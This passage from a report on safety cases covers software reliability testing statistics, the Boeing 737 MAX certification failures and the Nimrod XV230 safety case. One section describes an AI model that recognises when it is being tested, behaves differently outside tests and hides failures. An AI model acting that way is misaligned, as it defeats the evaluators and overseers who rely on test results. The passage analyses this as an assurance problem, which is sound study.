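Analysts did the third of these with a tool called MALPAS (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*). According to Welbourne, the whole demonstration took 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or one person-year for every 400 lines. He does not report how many faults the checks found. That number would help an outsider judge the claim that production had been excellent, which would be more credible with a few faults than with hundreds. In 1998 the study group recommended that the organisations involved record their experience in detail while people still remembered it.

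The group called the process very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the inspectorate accepted. But without this kind of evidence, a claim would be even more modest, since ONR's starting point for a computer-based system is a failure on about 3 demands in 10.

### How many failure-free tests support a claim

Suppose the software fails on a fraction *p* of demands. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor wants this to be no more than some small doubt *a*, so that software this bad would probably have been caught:

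(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln *a*. Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln *a* / ln(1 − *p*)

For 99% confidence, *a* is 0.01. If *p* is 0.001, the number of tests needed is −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or 4,603. The table gives rounded results for other claims.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 50% confidence |
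|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 690,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 6.9 million |

ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence when an operator justifies a safety system, but accepts 50% for the best estimates in a model of the whole plant's risk. The same claim can therefore rest on very different amounts of testing. Engineers at Darlington ran about 10,000 successful tests. By the formula, that gives only 63% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000, so the Canadian claim also depended on other evidence.

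All of these figures apply only if there are no failures. After a failure, the developers have to correct the software and start the count again, because the corrected version is a different program and may contain a new fault.

### What can spoil a perfect record

The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of failing. This assumption does not hold if one test leaves data in memory that affects the next, so ONR expects the system to start every test in an identical state. It also does not hold if the inputs that make a program fail lie close together, because a sequence of tests can then miss them all or hit several in succession.

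Testers also have to sample tests at the frequencies expected of real demands, so that common faults appear more often than rare ones. They can use service records for common faults, but a serious accident may never have happened at a plant of that design. Engineers then have to simulate the signals it would produce, and an error in the simulation affects every test based on it. A program that is reliable in one setting can be unreliable in another, so engineers cannot assume that its record at one plant applies to the next.

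Finally, testers must detect every failure, which with thousands of tests requires a second program, called a test oracle, to decide whether each response was correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests of a control algorithm at a British defence laboratory. One processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second with the oracle. Even at the slower speed, 46,000 tests would take less than three minutes. For small programs like this one, the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether the oracle is correct and the tests are realistic. An oracle based on the specification also cannot detect errors in the specification.

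### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries set much stricter targets than Sizewell B's, such as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years on one machine.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. One method is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. In their example, a command and control program had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold after nearly twelve times as much testing. Improvement slows because the faults that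 cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also considered good engineering practice and backup programs. Each adds some confidence, but they thought even the combined evidence fell far short, often by a factor of a thousand or more. They left open the use of such systems. Society could set a less demanding target and openly debate whether the risk was acceptable, instead of claiming a level of safety that nobody could demonstrate.

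Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, made a similar argument at about the same time. Testers who treat the program as a sealed box need an impractical amount of testing. They could instead look inside and combine the reliabilities of several versions, but then they have to know how often the versions fail together. For very low failure rates, measuring that also takes an impractical amount of testing.

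The reliability an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence, so neither argument sets a universal limit. A few lines of code with no operating system are much easier to justify than an air traffic control network. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. ONR's 1 in 10,000 is a judgment about current techniques, and its guide allows for a stronger claim if those techniques improve.

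### Bayesian replies

The 99% in the formula means that software that fails on at least 1 demand in 1,000 has at most a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. The probability that the software is good also depends on what the assessor believed before testing, which Bayesian methods take into account. Bishop and colleagues' calculation for the hospital pump was an early example of these methods, but it assumed that the tests were independent.

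Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption. In their model, *x* is the probability of failure on demand and *λ* is the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of *n* passes in a row is

(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* / (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

When *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. When *λ* is 1, software that passes the first test passes all the others, so it reduces to 1 − *x* for any *n*, and further tests add no evidence.

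They applied the model to three hypothetical assessors who were between 60% and 83% confident that a system met the 1 in 10,000 target. Each assessor also thought there was a 5% chance that test results would cluster. The lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rose as the system passed its first tests, but then fell towards zero as it kept passing.

In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that the tests are sound and the software fails once in 20,000 demands, which meets the target. The assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests are sound but the software fails once in 1,000 demands, and another 5% chance that it fails that often and the tests cannot reveal it.

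| Tests passed | Confidence that the software meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 4,603 | 93% |
| 46,050 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 11% |

The early passes rule out the combination of bad software and sound tests. But even the good software would have a 90% chance of failing at least once in 46,050 sound tests, so a perfect record begins to suggest that the tests are broken.

The result changes if the software might have no faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system is fault-free. The assessor therefore expects a perfect test record, so more passes cannot reduce confidence. But if there is a 5% probability that the tests are useless, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%, however many tests the software passes.

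The initial 70% must be based on evidence other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it fails at a particular rate. This gives production excellence a clear role in the calculation, but they also found little data on how often the recommended practices work.

### A model that can recognise a test

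All three assumptions can fail together if an AI model can detect that it is being tested. The tests no longer resemble real demands, because the model may behave differently when it sees no signs of a test. The results are no longer independent, since recognising the tests could explain every pass, as in Salako and Zhao's extreme case where *λ* is 1. Testers may also miss failures if the model hides them. A perfect record on 46,000 tests would then limit the failure rate only in situations that the model classifies as tests. Reactor software that receives only sensor readings has few clues that it is being tested, and engineers can imitate those readings closely. AI developers would also find it hard to argue that their software might be fault-free, because that argument requires a system simple enough to check.

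## Airliner certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer must show that the design meets many binding rules, which are far more detailed than the goals set for British nuclear operators. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Within two years, two of the aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people after a fault that Boeing had expected pilots to correct in about four seconds.

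### Severity classes and probability limits

The main rule for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations. The worse the effect of a failure, the less probable it has to be, according to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the guidance that applied to the MAX. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function of the aircraft could go wrong. They then class these "failure conditions" by their effects:

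| Class | Typical effect | Probability limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Less control or backup, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
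| No effect | None on safety | None | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where one in a billion comes from. Suppose that system failures should cause less than one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours, and that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause one. Sharing the target equally gives each condition

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

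The figure of 100 is a round assumption, so the limit is a way of dividing up an overall target. Aviation engineers also apply the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems.

### How the standards divide the work

Section 25.1309 is the law, and manufacturers use three industry standards to comply with it. One of these, ARP4761, from the engineering society SAE International, describes safety assessment methods. They include fault trees, like the one for the hospital pump, and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take each part in turn and work out what happens if it breaks.

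ARP4754A, also from SAE, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers who follow it write down the requirements, check that they are the right ones, and then check that the design meets them. They also use the severity classes to decide how rigorous the work on each system has to be. (SAE replaced both standards with new editions in 2023.)

DO-178C, RTCA's standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. These include planning, record-keeping and testing. At Level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the programmers must check much of the work.

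Meeting the Level A objectives does not justify claiming that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure how quickly a motor wears out, but software fails only when an input exposes a mistake in it. Showing that such inputs are rare enough would take billions of failure-free hours, as the calculation for Sizewell B suggested. DO-178C therefore specifies how carefully software must be developed, without setting a maximum failure rate.

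Programmers who follow DO-178C check their code against its requirements. If those requirements are wrong, well-written software can still do something dangerous. The flight-control function at the centre of both MAX crashes did what its requirements specified.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. A wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

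*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) worked. MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

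Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect and must move further. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with about 0.6 before. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later told Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

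Hours after the managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", even if the stabiliser moved as far as MCAS could take it. Its engineers reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it with the control column or the switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, the engineers expected pilots to follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser" and cut power to its motor.

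After the crashes the FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to join its own in reviewing the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the time that Boeing allowed for the pilots' response: one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

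4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. On the two accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds. At the same rate, that comes to about 2.5 degrees.

The classification shaped the design because a single failure may cause a "major" condition but not a catastrophic one. A single sensor was acceptable only because pilots were expected to respond to a failure. For less usual flight conditions, Boeing used the stricter class, "hazardous", which has a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. It met that limit partly by assuming that aircraft spend only a thousandth of their time in such conditions, so MCAS could fail about once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers objected that the one-thousandth figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was never meant for this calculation.

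They found no study that supported the four-second figure. The guidance specified how long test pilots should wait before reacting to a fault they knew was coming, and manufacturers had used that delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would react on ordinary flights. The three-second part of the figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

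Boeing also had contrary evidence of its own from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee staff, Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

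### What the simulator tests left out

The failed claim was that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser and deal with it at once. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The airline pilots therefore faced several alarms that pointed to different procedures, instead of the one clear problem the simulator pilots had to solve.

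On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They landed safely after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabiliser.

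Boeing's argument needed ordinary crews to recover from a false MCAS activation almost every time. Suppose MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 hours, the most that its class allowed. The resulting crashes would stay below one in a billion hours only if pilots failed to respond correctly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, and a simulator test with a few pilots could not show that. Some people blamed the accident pilots and the airlines' maintenance. The earlier flight gives that view some support, since it shows that a crew could recover, but it does not show that ordinary crews would recover that reliably.

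Boeing also missed the problem in its written analysis. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never separately examined a single false reading. Boeing assumed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because pilots would fully correct each of them. The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, so the rules for modified designs did not require a new assessment of them, although a powerful new function now depended on them.

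After the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked pilots to re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator, and they kept it in the same class, but Boeing did not repeat the failure analysis. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, while the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many certification decisions on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the organisation that made these decisions, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but later delegated that too.

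The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, but did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

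The House Committee staff emphasized Boeing's motives more. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the earlier 737. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

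In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. The next year, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety." The representatives' concerns stayed inside Boeing. At Hunterston, by contrast, ONR's own specialists read EDF's analysis and could keep the reactors shut until they were satisfied.

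### Would a safety case have exposed the assumption?

In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not tested how the combined alarms would affect pilots and had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. The FAA concluded that neither omission broke its regulations. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, warned the FAA in a covering letter that a manufacturer can comply with every rule and still not have a safe aircraft, because the rules cannot cover every interaction in a complex system.

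A safety case might have helped by making the four-second assumption visible to reviewers. Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal documents, separately from the requirements that depended on them. But an author can leave an assumption unsupported in a GSN diagram too, as the pump's maker did with its list of hazards. Boeing had a defeater for its claim, the 2012 simulator result, more than four years before certification. A diagram could have helped only if someone had been required to include that result or an outside reviewer had the right to ask for it.

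### Fifteen more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on dealing with a runaway stabiliser caused by a faulty sensor. The order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December 2018, as FlightGlobal reported, the agency finished estimating the risk if nobody fixed the fault. It predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every three years, according to the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The estimated death toll was more than 2,900.

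The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that such estimates often overstate the danger, and that the agency had arranged for Boeing to tell crews how to respond. The decision was less reckless than the figure of 15 makes it seem, because a few hundred aircraft flying for a few months would account for only a small part of a 45-year total. But until the software was ready, safety depended on pilots recognising the fault and following the procedure, and the Lion Air crash had just shown that they might not.

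Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had apparently cut power to the stabiliser, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later restored the power, after which MCAS activated again.

The FAA still did not ground the MAX immediately. Its notice to other authorities, *CAN 2019-03* (2019), acknowledged reports of similarities between the crashes but stated that the investigation had just begun. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA had required Boeing to show that the aircraft was safe before certifying it, but after the first crash the agency in effect waited for evidence that it was too dangerous to fly.

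### The redesign and the new rules

The MAX resumed passenger flights in the United States after the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

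The NTSB had recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a failure could set off before they assume that pilots will respond correctly. The joint review recommended that they justify the pilot response time for each failure with evidence. Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA may no longer delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The law also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf.

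The FAA issued two further rules in 2024. *Safety Management Systems* requires aircraft manufacturers, among others, to run a company-wide system for finding and controlling hazards. *System Safety Assessments*, in force since 26 September 2024, standardises the assessments under section 25.1309 and related rules. A working group had recommended changes to section 25.1309 in 2001, and in 2019 the joint reviewers called the existing guidance "geriatric".

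The second of these rules mainly targets latent failures, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). A latent failure stays hidden until something else goes wrong. The faulty sensors on the MAX set off several alarms almost at once, so stricter limits on latent failures would probably not have exposed Boeing's mistake. The FAA's new guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, does include a section on justifying assumptions.

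In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it also began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft again, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. They don't approve the design itself, so the FAA must still validate the assumptions about pilots before it delegates the assessment of a critical design feature.

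## RAF Nimrod XV230: a safety case that missed the hazard

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) long-range reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Unlike the 737 MAX, the Nimrod had a full safety case, finished the year before. The safety case listed the fatal hazard as H73, but the team that prepared it never assessed that hazard properly, and the independent adviser signed off the work without reading the reports.

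### Fuel next to a hot pipe

Eleven minutes after XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft, the crew reported a fire warning in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within another minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but the burning part of the lower fuselage had no automatic extinguisher and they could not reach it.

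An RAF board of inquiry had to work from photographs and recordings, because enemy forces cut short the examination of the site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The board concluded that fuel had probably collected in a "dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank, and ignited on a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led a second inquiry into the wider causes, agreed in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

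The danger had built up through three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979, then fitted the aircraft with permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. After that, fuel could overflow close to pipes as hot as 400 degrees.

### How the safety case was written

Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun when the Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third and finished in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser throughout.

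The Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work.

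At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

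The project team could have discovered the gap by reading the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work with little supervision. Its own plan required an independent safety adviser to audit the case, but it did not properly appoint one. When it later rated the outstanding hazards, it classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and approved work it had not read.

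The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have helped, but nobody involved them. Few of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew that a safety case existed. There was also a warning in November 2004, when the duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured while the safety case was still unfinished. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call".

### "Safe anyway"

According to the Review, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated writing the safety case as paperwork.

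A long service record is evidence of safety, but the Nimrod had changed during its service. Its permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when the safety case was prepared, and the RAF had begun using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. The record also included fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal. As with the Sizewell B software, a good record in one setting did not show that the system was safe in another.

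Haddon-Cave also blamed pressures from outside the project. From 1998 the MOD reorganised repeatedly, and its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The replacement aircraft was so late that XV230 was still flying when it would otherwise probably have been retired or stripped for conversion.

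The Review nevertheless held three managers at BAE Systems, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ responsible for their part in the safety case, and two former heads of defence logistics responsible for the cuts. It also recommended that the MOD recover the cost of the first two phases from BAE Systems, and the MOD agreed in principle.

### Paper safety and risk cases

Haddon-Cave called this failure "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer. He thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. Military safety cases were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and often came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The cases described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was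 sound.

Lord Cullen had reported much the same in 2001 after his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. He had heard that railway auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The MOD made military safety cases compulsory the following year, so it could have known about these faults by then.

GSN diagrams did not solve the problem. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also quoted Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped develop GSN and listed seven traps for safety case authors in 2008. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a flaw because a redesign would cost too much. Another is an imbalance of skills, where an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can criticise it.

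Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method and change its purpose. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that the people writing them should manage risk and not assume safety. A risk case would be short, and the armed services or their regulator would write it themselves. John McDermid, also of York, and Kelly had made the related point that no system is absolutely safe, so the author should argue that the risks are controlled and say where they are not.

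The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, a statement to the press, noted with approval. The most important was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work in April 2010. An outside panel later checked progress in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. Its report gives the MOD's response to each proposal, which can be compared with the current regulation, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*:

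| Haddon-Cave's proposal | MOD's response in 2009 | Current regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected, because a new name would add confusion | "Air system safety case" |
| The regulator owns each case | Agreed in principle, but gave ownership to the officers responsible for flying | One owner at a time, never the regulator |
| The services write cases in-house | Agreed in principle, but industry still supplies the first design case | The owner manages the case, and other organisations may supply parts |
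| Crews and maintainers play a major role | Accepted | They help to shape the safety requirements |
| Define a case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" | Accepted for aircraft | A "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the aircraft is safe |

The MOD accepted the new definition in the last row, but the regulation now uses wording close to the definition Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. The other three rejected proposals covered the officials who release aircraft for service, a professional body for safety experts, and the job title "Director General Change", which Haddon-Cave found Orwellian. None of the three concerned the content of safety cases.

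An influential paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues suggests that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise the paper, citing the MOD's rejection of Haddon-Cave's risk case and pointing out that he meant it to replace the safety case. They are right about the history, but it is a weak objection to the suggestion. The MOD rejected the name and the regulator's ownership, whereas Clymer and colleagues proposed a second document that argues against the safety case.

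### The current military rules

The current edition of RA 1205, Issue 8, replaced the previous one in 2022. In May 2026 the Military Aviation Authority (2026) listed it for routine review during the financial year.

Before an aircraft enters service, its safety case belongs to the senior official in charge of buying it. The case then passes to an "operating duty holder", an officer who is personally responsible for the risk to life from flying the aircraft. At least once a year, the duty holder must review the case and sign a safety statement, which declares that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and lists any areas of concern. Signing such a statement for XV230 would have made it hard for a duty holder to claim not to know that the safety case existed.

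Several other requirements address what went wrong with the Nimrod. The author must deal explicitly with high-risk activities, and the guidance names air-to-air refuelling as one. An accident, a major incident, a new use or a change to the aircraft's planned retirement date should prompt a fresh review. Under the guidance, an aircraft "is unsafe until it is proven to be safe", which reverses the old assumption.

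The rules on independent review are weaker. Before the aircraft enters service, an independent reviewer must examine the case. The reviewer must be competent and free from undue pressure, whether commercial or from superiors. The MAA also reviews the case before the aircraft goes on the military register. After that, the duty holder checks the case each year, mainly through a working group that the duty holder chairs. If the aircraft's use changes, the duty holder must "strongly consider" another independent review but does not have to commission one. The officer who signs the safety statement is therefore also the main person checking it, often for years at a time. The MAA itself belongs to the ministry that owns the aircraft, whereas ONR has no stake in EDF's reactors.

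Practice changed slowly after the rules improved. In 2012 the audit panel found that crews and maintainers were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. Ten years after the Review, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that people still used the term "safety case" inconsistently and that the equipment team often still managed the safety case.

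### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest, so someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons for thinking so. Leveson would instead have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave had reached a similar view of military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling" because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

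The Nimrod example only partly supports this criticism. BAE Systems did look for hazards and found the one that mattered. Bias can explain why the project team rated H73 as tolerable and why nobody worried about the other open hazards. But even if an engineer had set out to prove the Nimrod dangerous, the customer would still have had to read the result.

Mistakes in reasoning are a separate problem, since even an unbiased author can argue badly. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues, 2006) draws partly on a survey of real safety arguments, and its categories include circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. Such a survey shows that fallacies get past authors and reviewers, but not how often they lead to accidents, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad.

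Assurance engineers accept much of this but reply that a good safety case already includes the search for faults. Their first remedy is to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case's claims, and record them in the case with the answers. The ruptured duct on XV227 was an obvious defeater for the Nimrod case. Recording defeaters works only if leaving one unanswered has consequences. The Nimrod project team accepted a case in which 40% of the hazards were marked "Open", which was in effect a label for unanswered doubts.

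A second remedy is the counter-case, in which someone has the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. Reviewers have since tried this on an AI model. A counter-case for the Nimrod could have included decades of leaks, a very hot duct, fuel nearby and no extinguisher. Assigning the job also removes the awkwardness of being the only person in the meeting to object. But a critic who expects to be overruled may do the job half-heartedly.

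The third is review by outsiders, but hiring a separate company is not enough. QinetiQ was a separate company, but its customer was the project team it advised, its duties were unclear, and it endorsed the work without reading it. ONR's review at Hunterston had none of these weaknesses.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Even supporters of safety cases admit that nobody has shown they work. Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one or give the author's opinion, without data on whether they work.

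Good data would be hard to collect because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet has had one fatal accident every ten years on average, and its operator then introduces safety cases. If they make no difference, the chance of a decade without a fatal accident is about 37% (e⁻¹, if accidents occur independently at a constant rate). If they halve the accident rate, the chance rises to about 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵). An accident-free decade is only about 1.6 times as likely if safety cases halve the accident rate as if they do nothing.

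Industries also tend to adopt safety cases along with other reforms. After the Nimrod loss, the MOD created a regulator, made named officers responsible for risk, set up a new accident investigation branch and rewrote its rules, all within a few years. If military flying became safer afterwards, it would be very hard to tell how much better safety cases contributed.

The Review offers some support for safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss. This is a judgment about one accident, made with hindsight. Engineers with the same skill and care might also have found the hot duct through an ordinary inspection, without a safety case.

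## Infusion pumps: safety cases in medical-device regulation

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking the makers of infusion pumps for safety cases. It hoped to reduce the number of faulty pumps and to test whether safety cases could improve its reviews of medical devices in general. The FDA still recommends safety cases for pumps, but most other devices reach the American market without one.

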